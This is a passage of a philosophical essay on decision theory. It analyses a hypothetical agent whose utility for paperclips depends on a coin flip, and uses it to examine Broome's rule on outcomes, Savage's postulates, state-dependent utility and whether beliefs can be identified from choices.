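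The same calculation shows why the coin isn't like a fact about which copy one is. If two copies exist in the same world and both have the utility function "n if I am copy A, −n if I am copy B", merging them with equal weights gives 0.5n − 0.5n = 0 in every such world, so the merged agent doesn't care about paperclips at all. Under the coin-dependent function, making 100 paperclips regardless of how the coin landed also has an expected utility of 0. But no world contains both results of the flip, so the two terms never cancel within a world, and making 100 paperclips only if the coin landed heads still has an expected utility of 50.

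Skalse replied that merging isn't special to copies. Any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate when fighting would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation, so by the same argument, very intelligent agents would rarely differ in their goals. In cousin_it's view, copies can merge more easily because they reason identically until they observe something and hardly need to trade. Van Merwijk objected that an agent may not know it has copies, or may need to observe the world before it can change its own code. For example, two human sociopaths couldn't adopt an average of their goals without rebuilding their brains. In reply, cousin_it said the argument was mostly about idealised agents that choose a policy before seeing any evidence.

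### Can a coin result justify the difference?

Broome's own, stricter rule treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also gives a version that lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) treats these as two possible remedies, while Filipović reports that Broome considers them essentially the same condition. Broome calls a difference that can support a preference a justifier, and links justifiers to how good the outcome is. For example, Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly.

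Suppose a bare coin result is not a justifier. Then, by the first version of the rule, (heads, 100) and (tails, 100) are the same outcome, "100 paperclips", and the agent again strictly prefers a paperclip lottery to itself. If we instead keep the two outcomes separate and require indifference, the agent must give them the same utility, but its function gives them 100 and −100. Either way, the rule excludes the coin-dependent function and allows only functions of n alone.

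A coin result could easily be connected to something that justifies a preference. Suppose a hospital will use the paperclips to organise its records if the coin landed heads, while a saboteur will use them to jam the hospital's equipment if the coin landed tails. What people do with the paperclips would then be an excellent reason to want them only on heads, but a utility function that depended on their use could leave out the coin. The coin-dependent function includes nothing except the coin result that could make paperclips good in one case and bad in the other, and it is hard to see how the result could do that by itself.

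This argument counts against the plain maximiser too, not only against the coin. If preferences must track what is good, the plain maximiser has to explain why a world with 100 unused paperclips is better than a world with none. It can't, so Broome's rule would require it to be indifferent as well. The agent with the coin-dependent function values having many paperclips on heads and few on tails, and this preference is as basic to it as valuing paperclips is to the plain maximiser. A critic who takes the value of paperclips as given, and asks only whether the coin affects it, therefore assumes that the agent values paperclips independently of the coin, which it doesn't.

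Filipović objects more generally that we can't always identify justifiers independently. In a variant of Maurice's case, he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home. But to know that, we already need to know whether Maurice may rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different. Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. If we treated the coin similarly, outcomes would remain numbers of paperclips, and the axioms for paperclip lotteries wouldn't apply to an agent that cares about something else.

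Followers of David Hume deny that reason can judge ends at all. Mamou quotes Hume, who saw nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". On a moderate version of this view, preferences are irrational only if they are inconsistent with one another or rest on a false belief. If an agent wanted fewer paperclips on tails because it thought tails made them poisonous, we could correct that belief. The coin-dependent function involves no such belief, so a Humean has nothing to correct.

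Broome thinks this position collapses. Without a rule about which outcomes may count as different, transitivity rules nothing out, but any such rule declares some preferences irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't accept. Mamou replies that decision theory already assumes a description of the choice that captures what is relevant to the agent, and thinks that judging whether the description is right needs a separate theory. Filipović counts this reply among the attempts that fail. For the coin-dependent function, however, the description isn't in doubt, because we specified at the start that the agent cares about the coin.

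James Dreier proposed a test that keeps the Humean view but requires Maurice to really care about the relation between staying at home and the option he turned down. Mamou explains how this could show up in a choice Maurice can never face, between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". If he would prefer to stay at home, his distinction is genuine. The coin-dependent agent passes an analogous test, because it would strictly prefer (heads, 100) to (tails, 100) if it could choose between whole worlds. Mamou doubts that Dreier's test works in general. A different traveller might have the same cyclic preferences because visiting Italy makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable, but her story doesn't imply the preference that the test requires.

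The best-known challenge to the Humean view is Parfit's character who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain the day after. Parfit considered this irrational even though the man has no false beliefs, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Heads and tails seem equally arbitrary as reasons to want paperclips or to want them gone. But the man ignores how much the pain will hurt, which doesn't depend on the day, and paperclips have no comparable feature for the coin-dependent agent to ignore. Like Hortense, and unlike the coin-dependent agent, he will also disagree with his earlier self when Tuesday comes.

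Grace gives a milder example without this conflict over time. A creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. She sees no obvious internal pressure for it to change, because it isn't incoherent. Any pressure would come from outside. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together. Similarly, an owner who wanted paperclips regardless of the coin would have reason to change an agent with the coin-dependent function, though the agent would have no reason to change itself.

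Even if an agent may have any end, some ends may be impossible to achieve. *A desire that thwarts decision theory* considers someone whose only basic desire is not to maximise expected utility, and who knows this for certain. Suppose one of their options had lower expected utility than another. Choosing it would satisfy the desire, which should make it the better option, contradicting the assumption. So arguably all the options have equal expected utility, and whichever one the person chooses, they maximise expected utility and fail to get what they want. The coin-dependent function avoids this problem because it refers only to a coin and paperclips, not to its holder's decision rule.

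### Caring how a coin landed and caring that someone tossed it

A parent has one old car and two children. The parent is indifferent between giving the car to the older child and to the younger, but strictly prefers to toss a coin. If the only outcomes are "the older child gets the car" and "the younger child gets the car", this preference violates the axioms, because someone who is indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either outcome and any lottery over the two.

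The solution is again to include more in the outcome, in this case how the choice was made. "I tossed a coin and the younger child got the car" is then a different outcome from "I decided that the younger child would get the car". The parent's preferences are consistent if we give each outcome with a toss a utility of 1 and each outcome without one a utility of 0, because tossing the coin is then worth 1 and deciding is worth 0.

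The parent wants more than for each child to have a probability of 1/2. The parent could achieve that by asking the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, if both answers seemed equally likely, but few parents would think this as good as a toss. Also, the fact that the parent tossed a coin and the fact that the parent considered the two results equally likely are features of the world that an agent could bring about, but the probability itself is not.

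The parent cares that the coin was used but not how it landed. If the older child got the car on tails instead of heads, the toss would still be worth 1. For the coin-dependent agent, swapping heads and tails turns an act worth 50 into one worth −50. This agent doesn't care whether anyone uses the coin to make a decision, and would want paperclips on heads even if the flip had been an accident. Broome's rule can allow the parent's preference, since a toss treats the children fairly and fairness can make an outcome better. The coin-dependent agent has no such reason for its preference; it simply wants paperclips if the coin landed heads.

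## Savage's requirement that values not vary with the state

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage tried to derive both how likely an agent thinks each state is and how much it values each outcome from its preferences between acts. To separate the two, he required the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. An agent with the coin-dependent function can't do this if outcomes are numbers of paperclips. Adding the coin to the outcomes solved the problem for lotteries, but it creates a different problem here.

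### Deriving probabilities from preferences

*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) sets out Savage's result: if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his postulates, the ranking determines a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. An event is a set of states, so the coin gives four events: heads, tails, the certain event that contains both, and the impossible event that contains neither.

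Because the agent ranks only acts, Savage needed acts that could represent outcomes and events. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) identifies the two kinds. A constant act, such as "make 10 regardless", yields the same outcome in every state, so a ranking of constant acts is a ranking of outcomes. A binary act yields one outcome if some event occurs and another if it doesn't. If the first outcome is better, how much the agent likes the act shows how likely it thinks the event is.

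Of Savage's seven postulates, P1 to P7, we still need to check P2 to P5. P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, which we have already checked. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) describes P6 as a continuity condition and P7 as a technical one. P6 requires events as improbable as we like, which two states can't provide, but we can add a roulette wheel whose result the agent doesn't care about. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many outcomes, and no act here has more than 101.

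### The sure-thing principle

P2 is the sure-thing principle. If two acts give the same result in some states, the agent's choice between them must not depend on what that shared result is. *On rereading Savage* (2021) illustrates it with a race between horses A, B and C. Someone who prefers a bet on A to a bet on B should also prefer a bet on "A or C" to a bet on "B or C", because the two new bets pay the same if C wins.

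The coin-dependent agent obeys this. Take two acts that make 10 and 5 paperclips on heads, and the same number t on tails. Their expected utilities are

p · 10 − (1 − p) · t and p · 5 − (1 − p) · t,

and the difference is 5p, whatever t is. With a fair coin and t = 0, the acts are worth 5 and 2.5. With t = 100 they are worth −45 and −47.5. The agent likes the second pair much less, but its preference within the pair is the same.

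P2 also gives a meaning to preferences "given heads". Suppose two acts give the same number of paperclips on tails, but one gives 10 on heads and the other gives 5. If the agent prefers the first act, it prefers 10 paperclips to 5 given heads. It doesn't have to see the coin first, and P2 guarantees that this preference is the same whatever the number on tails.

### Where the agent breaks the rules

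P3 is Savage's requirement of state-independence. Given any event that isn't null, the agent must rank outcomes as it ranks the corresponding constant acts. (An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only there, as it would be if it were sure the event hadn't happened.)

Given heads, 10 paperclips are better than 5 by 5p, but given tails they are worse by 5(1 − p). No single ranking of 10 and 5 can agree with both, so P3 fails for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Karni and Schmeidler give an example of the same reversal, in which someone strolling in the park may prefer carrying an umbrella if it rains and not carrying one if it is sunny.

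P5 requires at least two constant acts between which the agent is not indifferent. For this agent, "make n regardless" is worth

p · n − (1 − p) · n = (2p − 1) · n,

which is 0 for every n when the coin is fair. So at p = 1/2 the agent fails P5 as well. This may seem strange, since P5 is there to exclude agents that don't care about anything, and this agent strictly prefers making 100 paperclips only on heads to making 100 only on tails. Savage could detect general indifference by looking at constant acts because he had already assumed P3. If an agent obeys P3 and is indifferent between all constant acts, it is also indifferent between all outcomes given heads and given tails, and therefore between all acts. Without P3 that inference fails. The coin-dependent agent has strong preferences in each state, and they cancel out in the constant acts.

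With a biased coin P5 holds, but another problem arises. If p is 0.8, "make n regardless" is worth 0.6n, so 10 paperclips count as a better prize than none. Under Savage's definition, as Gaifman and Liu give it, event E is at least as probable as event F if the agent likes getting the better prize on E, and the worse one otherwise, at least as much as getting the better prize on F, and the worse one otherwise. Here are the values of placing 10 paperclips on each of the four events.

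| Event on which the agent gets 10 paperclips | Value to the coin-dependent agent | Value to the plain maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails (certain) | 6 | 10 |
| Heads | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | −2 | 2 |
| Neither (impossible) | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the plain maximiser's values by 10 gives the correct probabilities. By the same test, the coin-dependent agent considers heads more likely than a certainty and tails less likely than an impossibility, which no probabilities can represent. The agent's beliefs are ordinary, because we used 0.8 and 0.2 to calculate its column. The test fails because it assumes that an agent wants the prize in every state, and this agent would rather not have it on tails.

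The coin-dependent agent satisfies P4, the postulate about likelihood, which says that the ranking of events must not depend on which prizes we use. Suppose a bet yields x paperclips if an event happens and a smaller number y otherwise. At p = 0.8, its value is 0.6y plus (x − y) times a weight, which is 0.8 for heads, 0.6 for the certain event, 0 for the impossible one and −0.2 for tails. Since x − y is positive, every such pair of prizes produces the same order. But the order isn't one of likelihood, because it ranks heads above the certain event and tails below the impossible one.

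Conversely, P3 holds and P4 fails in Karni and Schmeidler's life-insurance example. A person values wealth at its dollar amount if alive, and at the square root of that amount if dead, when it goes to the heirs. More money is better in both cases. Event F, in which the person is alive, has probability 1/20, and event G, in which the person is dead, has probability 1/3. A prize of $100 is worth 5 on F and about 3.3 on G, so F appears more likely. But a prize of $25 is worth 1.25 on F and about 1.7 on G, so G appears more likely.

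Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, explain that P3 keeps the order of outcomes the same in every state, and that P4 is mainly what keeps the relative distances between them the same. They study only cases where the distances change but the order does not, because outcomes in economics are usually money, and people want more of it in every state. The coin-dependent function reverses the order, so it departs further from Savage than most of the cases that interest economists.

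### What remains without state-independence

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a simpler framework than Savage's. Their acts assign each state a lottery with known probabilities instead of a definite outcome. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes this as combining a horse race, on which people have only their own opinions, with a roulette wheel, whose odds everyone knows. For example, an act could make 10 paperclips on heads if the wheel stops on red, and none on tails.

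Their first axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, applied to acts. To mix two acts, we mix the lotteries they assign to each state. This averages their expected utilities, so the earlier check of the coin-dependent function carries over unchanged. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, state what follows from these axioms alone. There is a function w(x, s) of outcomes and states such that the agent ranks each act f by

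V(f) = Σ w(x, s) · f(x, s),

where f(x, s) is the probability that the act yields outcome x in state s, and the sum runs over all outcomes and states. If an act yields a definite outcome f(s) in each state, and we write U_s(x) for w(x, s), this becomes

V(f) = Σ U_s(f(s)),

with one term for each state. For the coin-dependent agent the two functions are U_heads(n) = p · n and U_tails(n) = −(1 − p) · n. Nothing in the theorem requires them to resemble each other.

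Wakker and Zank report a theorem by Gérard Debreu that derives a similar sum in Savage's framework from the sure-thing principle and some technical conditions. That theorem doesn't cover the coin, because it assumes that at least three states are non-null and that more of the good is better in each of them. The 1980 theorem makes neither assumption.

Anscombe and Aumann also wanted to write each U_s(x) as P(s) · u(x), a probability multiplied by a utility that is the same in every state. This requires another axiom, that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every non-null state. The coin-dependent agent violates it, and no choice of P and u can represent its preferences. Since it prefers 10 paperclips to 5 on heads, P(heads) · u(10) must be greater than P(heads) · u(5), so u(10) > u(5). Its opposite preference on tails likewise requires u(10) < u(5).

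The extra axiom concerns only how lotteries are ranked, but it also excludes the person buying life insurance. When the odds are known, the ranking depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. While the person is alive, a 30 per cent chance of $100 has an expected utility of 30, compared with 25 for a certain $25, so the gamble ranks higher. After death, the figures are 3 and 5, so the certain $25 ranks higher.

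### A demand of rationality or a convenience?

Aumann expressed doubts about the requirement to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which was published in 1987 as an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze. Their correspondence produced the example of a man whose wife is gravely ill and for whom the value of money depends on whether she lives. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) modifies the example so that the husband is the patient. A neurological disease has paralysed him, and he may recover within the year. His wife values extra money more if he recovers, because she can then spend it with him.

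It is hard to find anything irrational in values that vary with the state. In a reply that Tsakas quotes, Savage called this problem with his requirement "serious" but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Similar cases are common in the economics of insurance. Karni and Schmeidler list insurance on things money can't replace, such as life, health and heirlooms, and add crime, which can lead to the loss of one's freedom. Wakker and Zank mention health insurance, since money is worth different amounts to the sick and the healthy. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) objects even to the assumption that the same outcomes are available in every state, which "makes no sense" when there is a risk of death or serious injury.

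Karni (2008) says in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that theorists impose state-independence to separate probabilities from utilities, that this makes the theory much less general, and that restricting a theory for mathematical elegance is bad scholarship. He also objects to the further assumption that a constant act gives the agent the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that P3 and P4 don't guarantee this. They exclude only some forms of state-dependent utility, so an agent can satisfy both and still value outcomes differently in different states. The coin-dependent agent violates the axioms themselves, and its choices alone are enough to show this.

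A better defence of P3 than elegance is that if an outcome's value changes with the state, its description leaves out something the agent cares about. Savage seems to have thought of it this way. In his example, which Gaifman and Liu retell, a woman must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit before a picnic without knowing whether it will be near a tennis court or near water. Savage says owning a racquet can't be an outcome, because its value depends on where the picnic is. The outcomes have to be things like "a refreshing swim with friends".

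On this reading, P3 is an instruction to the person building the model, and an agent that breaks it is not at fault. I think this reading is right, because the coin-dependent agent obeys the sure-thing principle and, as we saw earlier, never chooses a dominated act, so breaking P3 does not leave it worse off by its own standards. Condemning its preferences requires a separate argument, such as Broome's, that a coin result is no reason to value paperclips differently.

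### Putting the coin into the outcome

Savage's advice for the picnic suggests the same fix that worked for lotteries. The value of "10 paperclips", like that of "a racquet", depends on the state, so we replace it with two outcomes, (heads, 10) and (tails, 10). The utility of each outcome then no longer depends on the state in which the agent receives it.

But Savage's proof also needs constant acts, which means that for every outcome there must be an act that yields it in all states. No act yields (heads, 10) in all states, because if the coin landed tails, the act would have to make it true that the coin landed heads and that there are 10 paperclips.

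Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's own examples have the same problem. In one, a man is finishing an omelette, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One outcome is a six-egg omelette, so there must be an act that produces it even when the sixth egg is rotten. Similarly, Jane would have to enjoy a swim with her friends while sitting on a shadeless beach with her new racquet. We might make the six-egg omelette possible by letting a neighbour bring a fresh egg, but nothing similar can make (heads, 10) possible when the coin lands tails, because the outcome itself specifies how the coin landed.

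Peter Fishburn noticed in 1970 that the outcomes possible in one state may differ from those possible in another, and that the two sets may even have no member in common. He knew of no system of axioms that avoided assuming they were the same. When outcomes include the result of the coin flip, the two sets in our example have no member in common, with 101 outcomes possible on heads and another 101 on tails. None of the acts the agent could actually perform is constant, so P3 and P4 have nothing to apply to, and P5, which says that two constant acts exist, is false.

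If we included the impossible acts as a formal device, the postulates would hold and the test of likelihood would work. With p at 0.8, improving (heads, 0) to (heads, 10) would add 0.2 · 10 = 2 if done on tails and 0.8 · 10 = 8 if done on heads. But Savage wanted to derive probabilities from preferences an agent could show by choosing, and nobody can choose an act that gives an outcome containing heads when the coin lands tails.

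Gaifman and Liu offer a less drastic solution. They show that when a problem has finitely many events, acts and outcomes, two constant acts of different value are enough. We can find two if we include the coin's result in an outcome only when it affects the value. Having no paperclips is worth 0 on either result, so it can count as a single outcome. A better outcome is "no paperclips and 100 stamps", since each of the stamps from earlier is worth 1 to the agent however the coin landed. At p = 0.8, receiving the 100 stamps only if the coin landed heads is worth 80, and receiving them only if it landed tails is worth 20, which gives the right probabilities. We can also use the stamps to measure the value of other acts. Making 100 paperclips only if the coin landed heads is as good as receiving 100 stamps on an event with probability 0.8, so its utility is 0.8 on a scale where no stamps is 0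 and 100 stamps is 1.

Another solution is to compare outcomes directly instead of through constant acts. In their 1980 paper, Karni and Schmeidler let the available outcomes vary from state to state and suppose that the agent can also rank pairs of a prize and a state. Their example is a football fan who compares watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. They admit that it is hard to imagine someone actually facing this choice, but both options are possible, which we can't say of Savage's constant act. The coin-dependent agent can likewise compare (heads, 10) with (tails, 10), and it prefers the first.

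A third solution changes what counts as the same outcome by giving each result a score, which is the number of paperclips on heads and the number missing from 100 on tails. A score of 10 means 10 paperclips on heads and 90 on tails, and "score 10 regardless" is an act the agent can perform. On tails its utility is −n, which is the score minus 100, and subtracting a fixed amount in one state doesn't affect its choices. The agent prefers higher scores in both states, so P3 holds. P5 also holds, even with a fair coin, because the agent prefers scoring 10 regardless to scoring 0 regardless. With p at 0.8, 10 extra points on heads add 8 to expected utility and 10 extra points on tails add 2, so the agent now ranks events by likelihood.

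The same agent, making the same choices, breaks P3 if "the same outcome" means the same number of paperclips but obeys it if the phrase means the same score. *State-Dependent Utilities* gives a similar explanation of a puzzle Savage had found, in which two seemingly equivalent sets of preferences led to different probabilities and utilities. It attributes the difference to the two representations treating different acts as constant. Using the score also assumes that a point on tails is worth as much to the agent as a point on heads, which the agent's choices between acts can't confirm.

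## Why the agent's choices do not reveal its beliefs about the coin

Suppose an observer can offer the coin-dependent agent any choice between acts and record what it picks, but can't look inside it. From these choices, the observer can learn that the agent wants paperclips on heads and doesn't want them on tails, but not how likely it thinks heads is. In the comment that introduced the example, the AI has no information about the flip, but an AI that is 90 per cent confident of heads could make all the same choices.

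### Only the product shows

The agent ranks acts by a sum with one term for each state, and each term is a probability multiplied by a utility. With a fair coin, an act that leads to h paperclips on heads and t on tails is worth 0.5h − 0.5t. Now take a second agent that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and has the utilities

U(heads, n) = 0.556n
U(tails, n) = −5n.

The factors 0.556 and 5 come from dividing 0.5 by 0.9 and by 0.1. This agent values the same act at 0.9 · 0.556h − 0.1 · 5t, which is again 0.5h − 0.5t, so the two agents rank all acts alike. Both accept the bookmaker's offer to melt 1 paperclip on heads and 10 on tails, and both value the deal at 4.5.

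Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general recipe. Let P be the agent's probabilities and Q any other probabilities that are positive in every state. Define a new utility function by

V(s, n) = (P(s) / Q(s)) · U(s, n).

Multiplying V by Q(s) cancels the division and gives back the old product, so the agent's choices stay the same. The choices are therefore consistent with any probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that gives heads a 1 per cent chance would make the same choices if its utilities were 50n for heads and −0.505n for tails.

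The observer can find out the rate at which the agent trades paperclips in one state for paperclips in the other. Both agents trade them one for one. This could mean that the agent thinks heads and tails equally likely and cares equally about both, or that it thinks tails unlikely but cares about it a great deal. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of someone who buys health insurance. The purchase doesn't show whether they expect to be injured or think an injury improbable but terrible.

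However, rescaling can't remove the reversal. P(s) and Q(s) are both positive, so their ratio is positive, and multiplying −n by a positive number gives a function that still falls as n rises. An agent that prefers "make none regardless" to "make 100 only if tails" wants fewer paperclips on tails, whatever it believes about the coin. An observer can detect this only by offering acts whose results differ between heads and tails.

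Within each state, rescaling also preserves the agent's attitude to risk and its ranking of differences between outcomes. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify what an agent wants in each state that matters to it, but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified. The coin-dependent agent's choices show which outcomes it prefers on heads and on tails, but they don't separate the relative strength of those preferences from its beliefs about the coin.

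### Different rankings and different strengths

Utility can depend on the state without reversing any preference, as in the life-insurance example. Baccelli shows how this differs from a reversal by using variations on Aumann's husband, here called Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In each variation, x dollars are worth x to him if she lives. In one, he would become ascetic if she died, and x dollars would then be worth −x. This is the coin-dependent function with money in place of paperclips. Like the coin-dependent agent, this Mr Smith violates P3, the requirement that outcomes have the same ranking in every state, but satisfies P4. Baccelli believed that nobody had pointed out this combination before.

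Another Mr Smith would be downhearted after her death. He would still want money but enjoy it half as much, so x dollars would be worth x/2. His preferences are the same in both states even though his utilities aren't, and he satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. A dollar paid only if it succeeds is worth 0.5 to him, and a dollar paid only if it fails is worth 0.25. Savage's method treats the dollar itself as equally valuable in both cases, so it assigns success a probability of 2/3.

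The downhearted agent's utility from n paperclips would be n on heads and n/2 on tails. At p = 1/2, it would choose exactly like a plain maximiser that considers heads twice as likely as tails. No beliefs would make a plain maximiser always choose like the coin-dependent agent, because the coin-dependent agent's preference reverses on tails.

Tsakas thinks people often confuse state-independent preferences with state-independent utilities. It is easy to make the same mistake with the score from the previous section, which counts paperclips on heads and missing paperclips on tails. With that score, Savage's method gives heads a probability of 1/2 for both of our agents, which is wrong for the second agent.

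An agent may also be indifferent between all outcomes in some state. Baccelli imagines an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win but would be so appalled by his victory that money would no longer matter to her. She won't bet on him at any odds, so an observer who assumes that she values money equally whether he wins or loses would conclude that she thinks he can't win. Similarly, if an agent chose without regard to how many paperclips it would make on tails, it might be certain of heads, or it might be unsure of the result but have no interest in paperclips on tails.

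### Two currencies

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities we infer from someone's bets can depend on the currency of the bets. Baccelli gives a simple version with two possible events and two currencies, A and B. A unit of A is worth one unit of B in the first event and half a unit of B in the second. Someone is indifferent between winning a unit of A in the first event and winning one in the second. If we assume that A has the same value to them in both events, we infer that they assign each event a probability of 1/2.

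But a unit of B buys one unit of A in the first event and two in the second, so this person will value a bet in B twice as highly if it pays in the second event. If we assume that B's value is constant, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The person's preferences are the same whether we assume that A or B has constant value, and every bet they make fits both assumptions.

The stamps we used earlier to measure the coin-dependent agent's beliefs raise the same difficulty. They worked because we stipulated that a stamp is worth 1 to the agent whether the coin lands heads or tails. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't check this. The second agent would make the same choices about stamps as the first if a stamp were worth 0.556 to it on heads and 5 on tails. A good with a constant value lets us separate beliefs from utilities, but we can recognise such a good only if we already know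 one of them.

### Asking about other probabilities

Ordinary choices reveal only the products of an agent's probabilities and utilities, so some theorists ask for further evidence. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) use the preferences the agent would have if it held other, stipulated probabilities. They require these preferences to be consistent with its actual ones.

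Suppose we ask both of our agents to choose as though heads had a probability of 1/2. The first agent already believes this, so its choices don't change. The second now values acts at

0.5 · 0.556h − 0.5 · 5t = 0.278h − 2.5t.

The agent used to want one extra paperclip on heads for each one it gave up on tails, and now it wants nine. Moving it to even odds made paperclips on tails count nine times as much as before, relative to those on heads, so its actual odds on heads must be 9 to 1.

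Wakker's *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987) gives a consistency condition for outcomes that are lotteries. The actual and hypothetical preferences must rank the lotteries the same way within each state that affects the agent's actual choices. The ratios between the probabilities of those states are then unique. Wakker extends the result to outcomes that are not lotteries, such as sums of money. Agreement on the ranking is then not enough, because the utilities behind the two sets of preferences could rank the outcomes the same way but space them differently. He therefore adds a condition that compares strengths of preference. His theorem needs at least three states that affect the agent's choices. The coin gives only two, but we could get four by combining it with a roulette wheel.

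The method relies on the agent using the probabilities we stipulate. Its hypothetical choices also reveal only products of probability and utility, so if it used 0.6 instead of 0.5, we would infer the wrong belief and could not detect the error from those choices. Baccelli cites work by Karni and Philippe Mongin proving that choices under a single alternative set of beliefs do not uniquely identify an agent's beliefs. The evidence has to include comparisons between prospects that give the states different probabilities.

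Karni and Schmeidler provide such comparisons by giving the agent two preference relations, one over acts, as before, and one over state-prize lotteries. These lotteries assign stated probabilities to pairs such as (heads, 100). We could ask each agent to compare an even chance of (heads, 100) and (tails, 100) with the certainty of (heads, 0). The first agent is indifferent, because both are worth 0 to it. For the second, the lottery is worth 0.5 · 55.6 − 0.5 · 500, or about −222, so it prefers (heads, 0). Because the lottery's probabilities are stated, the agent's own belief about the coin doesn't affect the comparison, which therefore reveals only its utilities. We can then divide the products from its ordinary choices by these utilities to get its probabilities.

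Both preference relations must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree within each state. The probabilities are then unique for each state in which the agent prefers some prizes to others, which here includes both heads and tails. By the same method, if the election expert is indifferent between sums of money even when a lottery stipulates that the candidate wins, her refusal to bet reflects her desires rather than her beliefs.

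Some of these preferences could never be observed in the agent's choices. Baccelli sorts comparisons between lotteries by the probabilities they give to the states. If both lotteries give heads the probability the agent actually assigns it, the choice between them is an ordinary one. If both give heads some other probability, such as 0.7, the agent could face the choice if it had different beliefs. But our example compares a lottery in which heads has a probability of 1/2 with one in which heads is certain. The agent could face either lottery alone, but to choose between them it would have to hold two conflicting beliefs about the coin at once. We could learn this preference only in some other way, such as by asking the agent.

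Baccelli argued that any complete solution must go beyond ordinary choices if the agent can't influence the states. His hardest case is an agent whose utility for an amount of money x is x, −x, √x and −√x in four different events. Methods that rely on ordinary choices use some pattern that the states share, and he knew of no such method that could recover the agent's beliefs in this case.

### A witness who may have been guessing

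In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) tries to identify beliefs from ordinary choices alone by adding a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. Once the state is settled, the agent must not care about the proxy. In his example, the paralysed husband from the previous section joins a drug trial and has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. If he recovers, his wife doesn't care which he took, so money is worth the same to her in both cases. Bets that pay only if he recovers can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the placebo, given his recovery. Bets that pay only if he stays paralysed reveal the same for that case. Since she knows that the overall chance of a placebo is 1/2, these two probabilities determine how likely she thought his recovery was without the drug.

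Another of Tsakas's proxies is evidence that may be worthless, such as a prediction by a doctor who may be a charlatan. We can adapt this to the coin with a witness who says that it landed heads. The agent learns that she is equally likely to have seen it or to have guessed. If she was guessing, the agent still gives heads its original probability p. "Heads, and she was guessing" therefore has probability 0.5p, and "heads, and she saw it" has probability 0.5.

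Suppose the agent can choose between paperclips it will make only if the coin landed heads and the witness was guessing, and paperclips it will make only if the coin landed heads and she saw it. A paperclip is worth the same to the agent in both cases, because the coin landed heads in both. The two agents now choose differently. The first, with p at 0.5, considers 20 paperclips in the guessing case as good as 10 in the case where she saw the coin, while the second, with p at 0.9, needs only about 11 in the guessing case.

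This depends on the even chance that the witness was guessing being the agent's probability after it has heard her report. If the even chance applied beforehand instead, and a guessing witness says "heads" half the time, her report would make the second agent trust her more than the first agent does, because the second agent expected heads. If an agent's prior probability of heads is p, the probability that the coin landed heads and she said "heads" is 0.25p with her guessing and 0.5p with her having seen it. The first is half the second whatever p is, so both agents again want 20 paperclips for 10. The proxy works only if we know how likely the agent thinks it is, when it chooses, that the witness was guessing.

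Tsakas compares proxies with instrumental variables in statistics, which let researchers replace an implausible assumption with one they can defend. It is more plausible that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, given whether he recovered, than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. Her choices can't prove either assumption. Tsakas also describes methods that avoid proxies but have other drawbacks. One approximates beliefs by offering larger and larger payments, which is extremely expensive unless the payments are hypothetical. Another, by Jay Lu, studies how an agent's partly random choices change as it receives information, and may need a lot of data.

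### Agents that depart from expected utility

So far, each agent has used a single probability of heads. Mononen calls the failure to identify beliefs "a knife-edge case" that results from the linearity of expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each state a fixed weight, so it always trades utility in one state for utility in another at the same rate. If the rate does change, we can learn something about utilities from the point where it changes.

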